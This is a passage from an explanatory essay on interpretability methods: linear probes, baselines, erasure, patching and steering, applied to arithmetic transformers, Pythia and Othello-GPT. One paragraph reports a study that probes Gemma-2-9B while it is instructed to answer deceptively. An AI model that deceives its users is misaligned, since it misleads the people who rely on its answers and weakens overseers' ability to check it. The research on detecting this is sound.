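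An untrained network provides a different baseline. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network trained to design molecules. Probes on an untrained copy with random weights decoded every chemical property almost as well, with scores within 0.036 of those for the trained network. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could produce useful molecules, but the probes didn't detect this difference.

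A wide random network computes hundreds of arbitrary combinations of its inputs, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate many quantities. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated data generated from two hidden quantities. In a layer of 1,024 units, a linear probe was as accurate on a random network as on a trained one. But nearly all the variation in the trained network's activations lay along two directions, one for each hidden quantity, while in the random network it was spread over hundreds. Anyone claiming a structural correspondence should therefore examine how the activations are laid out as well as the probe's score.

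The remaining baseline, a probe on the raw input, tests Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be learned. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) applies all three baselines to eight language models. The models read engineering sketches as text that lists shapes and their measurements. One probe identifies the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. Another classifies the whole sketch as having too few constraints, the right number or too many. Scores run from 0 to 1 and weight every option equally.

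| | Relation between two shapes | State of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Flexible classifier on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe on untrained networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe on trained networks | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

With shuffled labels, the probes for pairs of shapes scored about 0.12, so memorisation doesn't explain their success. Training added roughly 0.2 to the score for pairs but only about 0.05 to the score for whole sketches, so the whole-sketch probe is poor evidence that the models learned anything about constraints. The flexible classifier, which used no language model, did about as well as the probes. This shouldn't count against the models, because no network can extract information about a sketch that its input lacks. For pairs of shapes, training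 put the information into a form that a weighted sum can recover.

### Four ways to intervene

Even a probe that passes all these controls doesn't show what the later layers do with the information. To find out, we have to change the activations.

Ablation can remove a route instead of a set of activations. Transformer layers use a process called attention to move information between the running totals at different positions. An experimenter can stop one position from attending to another at chosen layers without changing anything else. If performance collapses, the network needed information that travelled along that route, but the collapse doesn't show what that information was.

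Erasure is a more selective kind of ablation, which removes a decodable property and tries to spare the rest. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the experimenter replaces the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*.

For example, if *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), then *w* · *h* = 2 and *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's output is now zero, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and it would be zero for any other input treated the same way. A new probe may still find the property along another direction. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore trains a second probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes fail. The experimenter then checks whether the network has become worse at its task.

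Repeated removal can also damage information unrelated to the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that it makes random changes to the activations, and that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, are more precise. Researchers should also compare the effect of removing a probe's directions with that of removing random ones. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this comparison for a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Removing the probes' directions affected the network's behaviour about as little as removing random ones, whereas interventions on its whole internal state had much larger effects.

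Patching allows a more specific prediction than ablation does. If the activations copied in from the other input, called the donor, carry the information in question, the output should shift to what the donor's information implies. The result can depend on which output is measured, because the same activations can control one output and hardly influence another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment on a language model that mentions several candidate answers while reasoning. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, the experimenters replaced its state with one from a point where it was about to mention another. The model then named the donor's candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without patching.

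Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, *h*′ = *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength of the change. If the network uses this direction for the property, its output should change as though the property had changed. Adding vectors of the same length in random directions shows how much of the effect is due to the disturbance alone.

All four methods can give misleading results, particularly when they produce activations that no real input would. It therefore helps to combine them, as in the following study of arithmetic.

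### A quotient that stays where it is

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Each question gives a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30, and a digit position *D*, counted from zero at the right. In base 12, the number 500 has the digits 3, 5 and 8, since 500 = 3 × 144 + 5 × 12 + 8. The answer for position 1 is therefore 5. In general,

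answer = ⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and "mod *B*" means taking the remainder after dividing by *B*. For our example, 12¹ is 12, and 500/12 is about 41.67, which rounds down to 41. Dividing 41 by 12 leaves a remainder of 5.

A network might follow the formula by computing the power *B*^*D*, then the quotient *N*/*B*^*D*, and then the digit. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting weights. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out of training.

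The probes seemed to support the step-by-step account, with the steps apparently in the right order. The networks process *N*, then *B*, then *D*, and then produce the answer, so all the inputs to the quotient are available at the position of *D*. Linear probes at that position recovered the power with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. The final digit was easiest to decode late in the network, at one of the positions that produce the answer, with an R² of 0.94.

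In the first control, a linear formula applied directly to *N*, *B* and *D* scored only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient, so both were much easier to decode from the activations than from the input. In the second, however, both were already substantially decodable from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases almost as well as after training. Even at the layer where training improved the quotient's score most, it closed only about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. This doesn't settle whether the networks use the quotient, because training could have taught the later layers to use information that was already present before training.

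Darade and Thorat next stopped the output positions from attending to the position of *D*. Blocking this route in all ten layers, numbered 0 to 9, reduced accuracy to 32.06%, so the networks depended on information from that position. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when they blocked only layers 4 to 9 and at 91.04% when they blocked layers 2 to 9, but fell to 35.06% when they also blocked layer 1. The networks therefore depended mainly on what the position of *D* held very early on. This counts somewhat against the step-by-step account, because the quotient is most decodable at layer 2, but it is not decisive, because probes could also decode the quotient quite well before that layer.

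Patching gave clearer evidence. Darade and Thorat ran the network on one question but replaced what the output positions read from the position of *D* with what they would have read there in another question, the donor. They changed nothing else. Suppose the original question is our example, with the answer 5, and the donor has the same base and digit position but the number 900. The donor's quotient is 75, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. If the route from *D* to the output positions carries the quotient, the network should now answer 3. If it carries only the digit position, the answer should still be 5. A donor that differs from the original only in having digit position 0 should change the answer to 8 in either case.

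They patched every layer of the route, using questions that the networks had originally answered correctly and donors with different answers.

| What differs in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number *N* | 100% | 0% |
| Base *B* | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

This route therefore carries information to the output positions about which digit to report, but nothing about *N* or *B* that affects the answer. A probe can read the quotient at the position of *D* almost perfectly, but the tested route doesn't deliver it to the output. In this respect it resembles the spare copy of the board in the noughts-and-crosses network. The last row is needed to rule out the possibility that the patch was too weak to change anything.

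This result concerns only one route, so the quotient could still reach the output another way, or the output positions could compute it themselves. Darade and Thorat investigated the first possibility by searching for a small set of attention routes that could do the task. They kept about a fifth of the possible connections and still got 93.40% accuracy. In these reduced networks, *N*, *B* and *D* mostly reached the output positions separately, and the search found no stable route that combined all three beforehand. Other sets of routes might also work, and how the output positions combine the three inputs remains unknown. The networks may well follow something like the formula at those positions, but we can reject the more specific claim that they calculate the quotient at the position of *D* and then send it to the output.

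Probes can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image networks trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the count was hard to decode from the activations at the objects' positions, yet patching those activations strongly affected the answer. In the last layer, probes could accurately decode the count from the same positions, but patching the activations there had no effect on the answer.

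### Better answers, but not from the probe's direction

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether models used the information that probes could decode at different stages of training. Xun studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies during training, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Even at step 1,000, linear probes separated the answers to simple tasks with a score of at least 0.990, where 0.5 is chance. Xun then steered each model along its probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, this had no more effect than steering along random directions. In four of the other five, all in the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made the model less likely to give it.

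The paper provides little evidence that representations ever become causal, although its subtitle claims that they become readable before they become causal. Only one combination showed a significant effect in the right direction, and with 48 comparisons, about two significant results would be expected by chance. Neither of Xun's two preregistered hypotheses about when control emerges received clear support. For the two largest models, measurement noise was greater than the largest effect found anywhere in the experiment, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

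Meanwhile, the models' own answers did improve. For the largest model, a score of how well its output separated right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.524 to 0.909. That improvement apparently came from something in the model other than the direction the probe found.

Liang and colleagues found a similar gap in finished models. They asked the same eight models to name the relation between two shapes, using pairs on which the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725. The models' answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344, where guessing would score 0.125. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences helped, but the best model reached only 0.380. Steering did no better than random directions: at the greatest strength, it changed "no constraint" to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, compared with up to 8.2% for random directions.

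Their patching experiment doesn't show that the models use the decoded information, because it measured the probe's predictions rather than the models' answers. After corrupting the input for one shape, they restored its original activations at layer 4 and recovered 75% to 84% of the probe's original predictions.

Further training on 400 examples raised the scores of three of the models to between 0.637 and 0.699. The models may have learned to report relations they already represented, or the training may have changed the representations themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

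### When the probe picks the wrong direction

Steering may fail because the probe found the wrong direction, even if the network uses the decoded information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, and the network may use only one of them, or none. *Pretty Linear Liars* explains how the standard way of fitting a probe to a numerical property can favour the wrong direction.

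Suppose we describe the activations using directions that vary independently of one another. The weight that the probe gives each direction is then

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has no penalty, so λ = 0. Take one direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the property, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which could easily be an accident of the sample. The first gets a weight of 0.25 and the second gets 10. An ordinary probe therefore points almost entirely along a direction in which the activations hardly move. With λ/*n* = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

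The researchers tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of people born in the twentieth century. They changed only the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction to match another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the second person's. The average squared error was 13.7 without any intervention and still 13.7 with the ordinary probe's direction, although that probe had fitted the birth years best. A penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained specifically to change the output.

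Testing the probes on new people would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the ordinary probe did worse than the penalised one. A test on new data would have missed it in a small transformer that the researchers also studied, because the ordinary probe decoded that data about ten times more accurately than the penalised one. Steering with the ordinary probe still had no effect.

The researchers chose the penalty that steered best, so selection partly explains its success. But they chose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted solely to decode, and one of them pointed within 30 degrees of the direction trained to change the output. Both networks used information that had looked unused, along a direction nearly at right angles to the ordinary probe's.

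In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer deceptively. Erasing the probe's whole direction changed the model's answer, "True" or "False", for 18.1% of statements. To find which components of the activations were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few recognisable features. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

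Ablating 16 features that ranked highly for both probe alignment and sensitivity changed 12.1% of answers. Ablating the 16 most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6%, and ablating 16 random ones changed less than 1%. The probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features drive the answer, but sensitivity alone was no better, since its top 16 features changed only 5.4%. Because both rankings are imperfect, the small overlap between them doesn't mean that the model doesn't use 88% of what the probe reads. When Tiwari and colleagues also took into account how active each feature was, they used the probe to find 16 features that changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as the whole direction.

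These percentages count all changed answers, whether they got better or worse. In one test of 800 statements, ablating the shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The results show that the features influence the model's answers, but not that they help it distinguish true statements from false ones.

### A case where decoding and use coincide

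In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement between probing and erasure in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. They computed the direction from the model's average representation of images to its average representation of text, then erased this direction while the model answered text-only questions. Erasing it at one early layer cut accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about following movement instructions, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Erasure did the most damage at the same layer where a probe for this direction worked best.

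Probing and erasure did not agree in every model. In BAGEL, which has separate routes for understanding and generating images, a probe along the corresponding direction for the understanding route was 73% accurate, but erasing that direction did no particular harm to spatial reasoning. In Chameleon, the direction was both readable and needed for navigation. But this direction is a contrast between text and images, and Zhang and colleagues leave open what form the spatial information takes, so Chameleon could depend on the direction without having a map of the places it is asked about.

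## Othello-GPT judged by the criteria

Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, is the best-known example of a network claimed to contain a map of its world. Researchers can decode the entire board from its activations. They can also edit how the activations represent one square, and the network then predicts the moves that would be legal on the changed board.

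Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. They take turns placing a disc, one playing black and the other white. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board but may change colour many times, so a list of moves shows at a glance which squares are full but not who owns them.

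### From lists of moves to a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and nothing in the data stated which squares are next to each other. In new games, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised whole games, they trained it again without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Even if every mistake came in the quarter of games with the missing opening, the rate there would be about 0.08%.

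The claim about Othello-GPT is easier to state than the one about the ring line. The target is the board, the vehicle is the activations after each move, and the standard of success is whether the predicted moves are legal. Every game in the training data is legal, so the data matches the rules of Othello, whereas what passengers write about the trains can differ from when they run. It is unclear whether the target includes only the contents of the 64 squares or also the lines that connect them.

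Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network it was wrong about 25% or more, so the low error didn't come from the probe alone.

Li and colleagues then edited the board encoded in the network's activations. They chose a square, adjusted the activations in small steps until the flexible probe's output for that square changed to a different colour, and let the network continue. They repeated the edit at each later layer because the next layer otherwise tended to restore the original colour. They tested 1,000 positions where the edited board could occur in a legal game and 1,000 where it couldn't.

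The score for each prediction compares the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top-ranked moves. It adds the illegal moves included to the legal moves missed, so each wrong choice counts as two errors. For boards that could occur in a game, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. The network must therefore have listed exactly the right moves in at least 94% of those positions after the edit.

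Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. Let *s* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

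colour = *s* × *t*.

A linear probe can add *s* and *t* with any weights but can't multiply them, so it will get at least one of the four combinations wrong. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty", accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%. Always guessing the most common colour for each square at each turn is right 61.8% of the time.

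Researchers could now edit the model's internal board by steering each layer along the probe's direction. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) also found that such edits worked almost perfectly. The table gives the average number of errors, judged against the edited board.

| Edit | Experimenters | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, board that could occur | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
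| Change a disc's colour, board that couldn't occur | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by steering | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by steering | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Steer in the second half of the game | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The parts of this code differ in how much the network had to learn. Attention in the first layer passes on which squares players have already used, and right after that a probe can tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. That information is a simple function of the list of moves, so it wouldn't count as a learned world model under the later definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. It is much harder to work out from the list who owns each disc, and probes for ownership become highly accurate only several layers later.

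Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the network often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first from which a probe can recover the whole board. This held even when the probe had to get only 90% of the squares right, or only those that make the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares may be legal moves, so the network could do well with a rougher rule. But the last row of the table shows that the board still affects its predictions at this stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network either has several ways of finding legal moves or approximates them early and then uses the board to improve the result.

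### A thousand small patterns

A person who knows the rules of Othello can apply one rule to any square, but Othello-GPT seems to use a great many narrower ones. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by researchers in a training programme, describes rules that each concern a few particular squares. When someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one such rule makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, but later layers usually correct the error.

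The researchers found something similar in the step from the board to legal moves. A move is legal when the board contains one of certain patterns, such as two of the opponent's discs in a row followed by one of the player's own. A corner square has 18 such patterns, because the row, the column and the diagonal can each contain between one and six trapped discs, and the whole board has 1,036. The researchers looked for neurons that become active when the board contains any of a small group of patterns, all of which make the same move legal. They scored each neuron from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is active in exactly the right positions. In three of the later layers, neurons scoring above 0.99 covered 75.2% of all patterns.

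Removing such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Removing one in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, perhaps because those neurons lower the probability of moves that are already likely, to make all legal moves equally probable. We would expect the small effect in the middle layers if many neurons contribute to the same prediction, but also if each neuron matters little. The report acknowledges that the network might also have a single compact algorithm.

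Readers of the report questioned whether local rules and an algorithm are alternatives. A normal program for finding legal moves also checks one square after another. If a computer ran all those checks at once, someone who hadn't seen the program might mistake them for a thousand unrelated rules. Another reader pointed out that a transformer can't start its calculation for one move from the finished board it computed for the previous move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work out the board from the whole list of moves, so rough rules that correct one another may be close to the best it can do.

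These are good reasons not to treat "bag of heuristics" as the opposite of "world model". The network can compute the board state with rough rules and still use the result as a board. The local rules matter more for whether its model is structural, because a network that checks each pattern with separate neurons may not need a general way to represent a line.

### Other networks and other rules

Most of these findings concern a single network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. With the full set of random games, the models had error rates below 0.1%, though they did worse when predicting two moves ahead. The models' internal features of the board could also be aligned with one another, with an accuracy of up to 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard call this much stronger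 evidence for a world model, but they didn't intervene on the activations. They also measured the alignment on models trained on only 20,000 games, which still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on the random games. Because these models play so badly, their similar features are weak evidence that such features make good play possible.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of the game, which makes their evidence more informative. They trained networks of the original size on two games at once, with 20 million records from each. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move changes the colour of only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs leave the board, and a move is legal if it is next to any of the player's own discs. The same list of moves can therefore produce different boards depending on the game.

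The researchers trained a separate probe for each game and used it to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game. This worked nearly as well as using that game's own probe. The result held even for standard Othello and DelFlank, although the two probes' directions for the same squares were only moderately similar, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The network apparently represents the board in much the same way under both sets of rules.

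The model partly separates its tracking of which rules apply. When a list of moves is legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip, a component in the fourth layer responds strongly to squares whose contents differ between the two games and hardly at all to the rest. The fifth layer passes this signal on. Chawla and colleagues steered these components and measured standard Othello's share of the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the games. The share was 0.48 before steering, rose to 0.68 when they steered towards standard Othello, and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering a similar component that carried little of the signal made no difference.

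The network doesn't always represent both boards. By the tenth move, only about 19 in 20 million DelFlank games are expected to still be legal in standard Othello. On move sequences that are legal in both games, a probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate at the fifth layer, but a probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. Anyone claiming that this network has a model of DelFlank should therefore specify which games the claim covers.

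The last variant keeps the rules of standard Othello but shuffles the names of the squares. The two probes' directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to random directions. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network ordinary games and rotated its activations at any of the first seven layers, it predicted the corresponding moves under the shuffled names almost perfectly. Since a rotation leaves all distances and angles unchanged, the network must arrange the two boards in nearly the same way. They trained each network only once and tested only one size, so we don't know how far these results generalise.

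### The match with the board

Suppose the activations represent all 64 squares correctly, and an experimenter edits one. They now match the real board on only 63 squares, and the edited board on all 64 instead of 63. If the match contributes to success, the network should get worse at the real game and better at the edited one.

The second prediction is clearly right, since errors on the edited board fell from 2.68 to 0.12. Li and colleagues don't report the edited network's errors on the real board, but their other figures allow an estimate. The two boards' lists of legal moves differ by 2.12 moves on average, so predictions that are only 0.12 errors away from the edited board's list must be about two errors away from the real board's. Before the edit, the network almost never predicted an illegal move.

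As with the rebuilt ring line, the same moves score well or badly depending on which board the activations match, so the change to the activations can't explain the scores by itself. General disruption is also an unlikely explanation, because a disrupted network would hardly predict exactly the moves that are legal after one square has changed. The success on boards that can't occur in a legal game is especially useful evidence, since the network could not have stored answers for them during training.

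The evidence has gaps. The experimenters used the edited board only to score the answers, and a complete test would vary the actual board as well as the activations. They also compared just two degrees of match, one square apart, so the results don't show whether success declines steadily as the match gets worse.

### Single squares or relations among them

None of this requires the activations to represent how the squares are related. Each edit changes the contents of one square, so sixty-four separate detectors would pass the same test if the later layers were connected to them in the right way.

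The later layers respond to how the discs are arranged. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the network's chosen move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. Suppose a player is about to move on A1, with the opponent's discs on B1 and C1 and the player's own disc on D1. If C1 changes colour, A1 is still legal because B1 is still trapped. If B1 changes colour, nothing on that line is trapped. Consistent with this, when a move trapped several discs in a line, only the one nearest the move mattered to the network's prediction.

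That is much more than detectors for empty squares could do, but the pattern neurons are enough to explain it. Each could be connected to its own few squares, like the line-completing units in the noughts-and-crosses network. The match with the board's lines would then be in the connections, as it is in that network, and no component would need to respond to relations among the activations, such as how close the directions for two squares are.

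The activations show some signs of reflecting the board's layout. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights for each square and joined neighbouring squares, the plot roughly resembled the board's grid. But a jumbled version of the grid also appeared for an untrained network. Yuan and Søgaard report that squares with similar features tend to be close on the board. Neither result shows that the network uses the layout. Neighbouring squares often have related contents, and that alone might make their features similar.

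The results on DelFlank don't settle the matter either. Legal moves depend on neighbours in DelFlank and on lines in standard Othello, yet the same edits work in both games. We would expect this if the network kept a plain list of what is on each square and applied different connections to it, but also if it had a map, since people can use one map for different purposes. Telling the two apart requires the evidence Artiga asks for, which comes from disturbing the layout while keeping each square's contents readable, and none of these experiments provides it.

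### How strong a verdict?

Yetman argues that Othello-GPT has representations. He first rejects the main alternative, that the network looks up memorised answers, because a look-up table can't answer questions that aren't in it, and the network still played legally when one of the four openings was left out of its training. A looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs and gives them similar answers, could handle new games, but only by comparing their features with stored ones, which Yetman regards as a form of representation. Similarly, the suggestion that the network merely compresses its training data doesn't rule out representation, since compression may be how it forms representations.

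Yetman accepts that good play alone can't prove this, because a simple trick might produce the same behaviour. But the probes show that the activations carry information about the board in a form the network could use, and the edits show that this information has a causal role in its moves. Othello-GPT therefore meets all four of Yetman's conditions, and the paper concludes that we can be "very confident" that some of the network's behaviour depends on representations.

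The argument from the missing opening is weaker than it looks. As Li and colleagues note, different openings can lead to the same board, so the network may have seen many of the test positions in games that began differently. The test rules out a table of complete games, but a collection of local rules would also pass it, since a rule about A4, B4 and C4 works equally well after any opening. Yetman can reply that the local rules still read and update a record of the board. The edits support this reply, which makes them stronger evidence than the missing opening, and they justify the conclusion that the network uses a representation in Yetman's sense.

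That sense is broad: it covers simple detectors and doesn't require the network to succeed because its activations match the board. The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT does succeed for this reason, at least for the contents of the squares, but much weaker evidence that its activations represent the board structurally. The late-game results also call for caution, since the network may find some legal moves without needing the full board.

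A stronger verdict might be defensible if the connections count as part of the vehicle, because the lines on the board would then have a counterpart in the network that its play depends on. The probes and edits didn't test this claim, so it needs its own evidence. Removing individual pattern neurons is a start, but a 1.5% change in the probability of a move doesn't show how much of the network's success depends on its connections matching the lines. An experimenter could find out by reconnecting those neurons to the wrong squares, a few at a time, and counting the illegal moves.

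## Testing whether the match explains success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require that a structural representation help cause success by matching its target. One way to test this in Othello-GPT would be to reconnect its neurons and count its illegal moves. A simpler, constructed example is a network that reports travel times between the six stations of the ring line, and whose activations for those stations form an accurate circle. All fifteen of its answers are correct, and a test has to show whether they are correct because the circle matches the line.

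### Exchanging the points, the stations or both

Suppose the later layers measure arcs. As with A and B on the rebuilt line, the score falls from 15 to 7 if we exchange either the opposite points *b* and *e* or the stations B and E, and it returns to 15 if we exchange both. This is a crossed test because it varies the circle and the line separately.

The network has no contact with the trains, so the experimenter can test the edit without changing the railway. The same answers can be scored against both the real timetable and an imaginary one with B and E exchanged. This distinguishes a network that now computes as if the two stations were exchanged from one that the edit has merely damaged, whose answers should be poor by both timetables. A circle with its points in random order gives the right time for 5.4 of the 15 pairs on average, so a score of 7 on the real timetable is close to chance,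 whereas 15 on the imaginary one is very unlikely to be luck. The Othello edits were persuasive for the same reason. A rat or a robot would be harder to test because it senses its surroundings, so the experimenter would have to change them physically, for example by moving walls.

### Distorting the circle by degrees

Exchanging *b* and *e* compares only two degrees of match. The experimenter needs several to test whether success rises and falls with the match, and should work out the expected score for each before running the network. Exchanging *a* and *c*, for example, does less harm than exchanging *b* and *e*. B lies midway between A and C, and E lies opposite B, so A and C are still 10 minutes from B and 20 from E after the exchange. Only the four pairs that join A or C to D or F give wrong answers, which leaves 11 correct.

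The table also shows how far the points move in total, measured in radii of the circle.

| Change to the circle | Total distance moved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 |
| Exchange *a* and *b* | 2.0 | 7 |
| Exchange *a* and *c* | 3.5 | 11 |
| Exchange *b* and *e* | 4.0 | 7 |
| Exchange *a* and *c*, and also *b* and *e* | 7.5 | 3 |
| Turn the whole circle by 60 degrees | 6.0 | 15 |

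The size of a disturbance is again a poor guide to its effect, since exchanging *a* and *c* moves the points further than exchanging *a* and *b* but makes fewer answers wrong. An experimenter who tried only the third, fourth and fifth rows would see the score fall from 11 to 7 to 3 as the disturbance grew, and couldn't tell whether the change in the match or the size of the disturbance caused the drop. A good set of edits therefore includes large ones that preserve the match and small ones that spoil it.

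Chen and colleagues' experiment on city coordinates varied the match in a real network, though less finely. According to Williams, pushing the activations towards the true coordinates improved performance far less than pushing them away reduced it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were already near their best, so a more accurate map could help them only a little. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that a closer match helps only up to a point. But a score for naming the correct country doesn't distinguish a misleading map from general damage. Pushing Tokyo's activations to Madrid's coordinates and checking whether the model answers "Spain" would distinguish the two.

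### A table that passes both tests

The network might produce every score in the table without measuring an arc. Suppose its later layers find which of the six original positions is nearest to a point, treat the point as the station that belongs there, and look up the time in a stored list. When the experimenter exchanges *b* and *e*, this network treats B as E and E as B, and gives the same answers as a network that measures arcs. It also passes the crossed test, scoring 7 on the real timetable and 15 on the imaginary one.

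Unlike the table that ignored the circle, this one depends on it, but only to tell the stations apart, much as the thermostat used its altered strip. If training had put the six points in any other order, the same table would have given the same fifteen correct answers.

The exchanges can't detect the table because they always put a point where training had already put some station, but a small shift can. If the experimenter moves *b* by 12 degrees towards *c*, it is still much closer to its own original position than to any other point's, so the table's answers don't change. A network that measures arcs now gives 12 minutes to A instead of 10, and 8 to C instead of 10. All five of its answers about B are wrong by two minutes. This is the kind of evidence Artiga asks for, since the arcs match the line less well although each point still identifies its station. The measure of success has to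 be fine enough to detect these errors. If the experimenter accepts any answer within five minutes of the truth, the shift will appear to have no effect.

A larger shift tests whether the network can use a position it never encountered in training. We move *b* halfway between *c* and *d*, and mark the answers against an imaginary line on which station B is halfway between C and D. A network that measures arcs should get all the times right, including 5, 15 and 25 minutes, which appear nowhere on the original line. The table below gives the answers in minutes. To answer the question about C or D, the look-up tables also need an entry of zero for the time from a station to itself.

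| From B to | Measures arcs | Treats B as C | Treats B as D | Averages C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| F | 25 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

A table that picks the nearest station gets all five wrong, however it breaks the tie between C and D. The comparison is fair only if the network can output the right answers. If it can output only 10, 20 or 30 minutes, it can't give 25 even if an earlier layer measured the arc correctly.

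### Does a table that averages use the circle?

In the last column, the later layers find the two stations on either side of the point and average their stored times, giving more weight to the closer station. This complicates the test because the results are exactly the same as those of a network that measures arcs. A network may blend neighbouring answers like this without being trained to, since small changes in activations often produce small changes in output.

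The averaging table does use some of the structure. Its answers about the moved station are right only because C and D are neighbours on the line as well as on the circle. A second averaging network with the same stored times, but with its points in the order A, D, B, E, C, F around the circle, would also answer the fifteen ordinary questions correctly. But if we moved its point for B halfway between *a* and *d*, it would place B 15 minutes from each of the other five stations, which is impossible anywhere on the line.

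Neither averaging network has to have the points in the right order to answer the original fifteen questions, though. If passengers never ask about anything else, the order explains none of the first network's success, and for that task we can credit it only with six detectors. On the wider task of handling stations in new places, its success depends on which points are neighbours, so we can reasonably credit it with a structural representation of that relation. A claim about the lengths of longer journeys would need more evidence, because the network gets those from its list.

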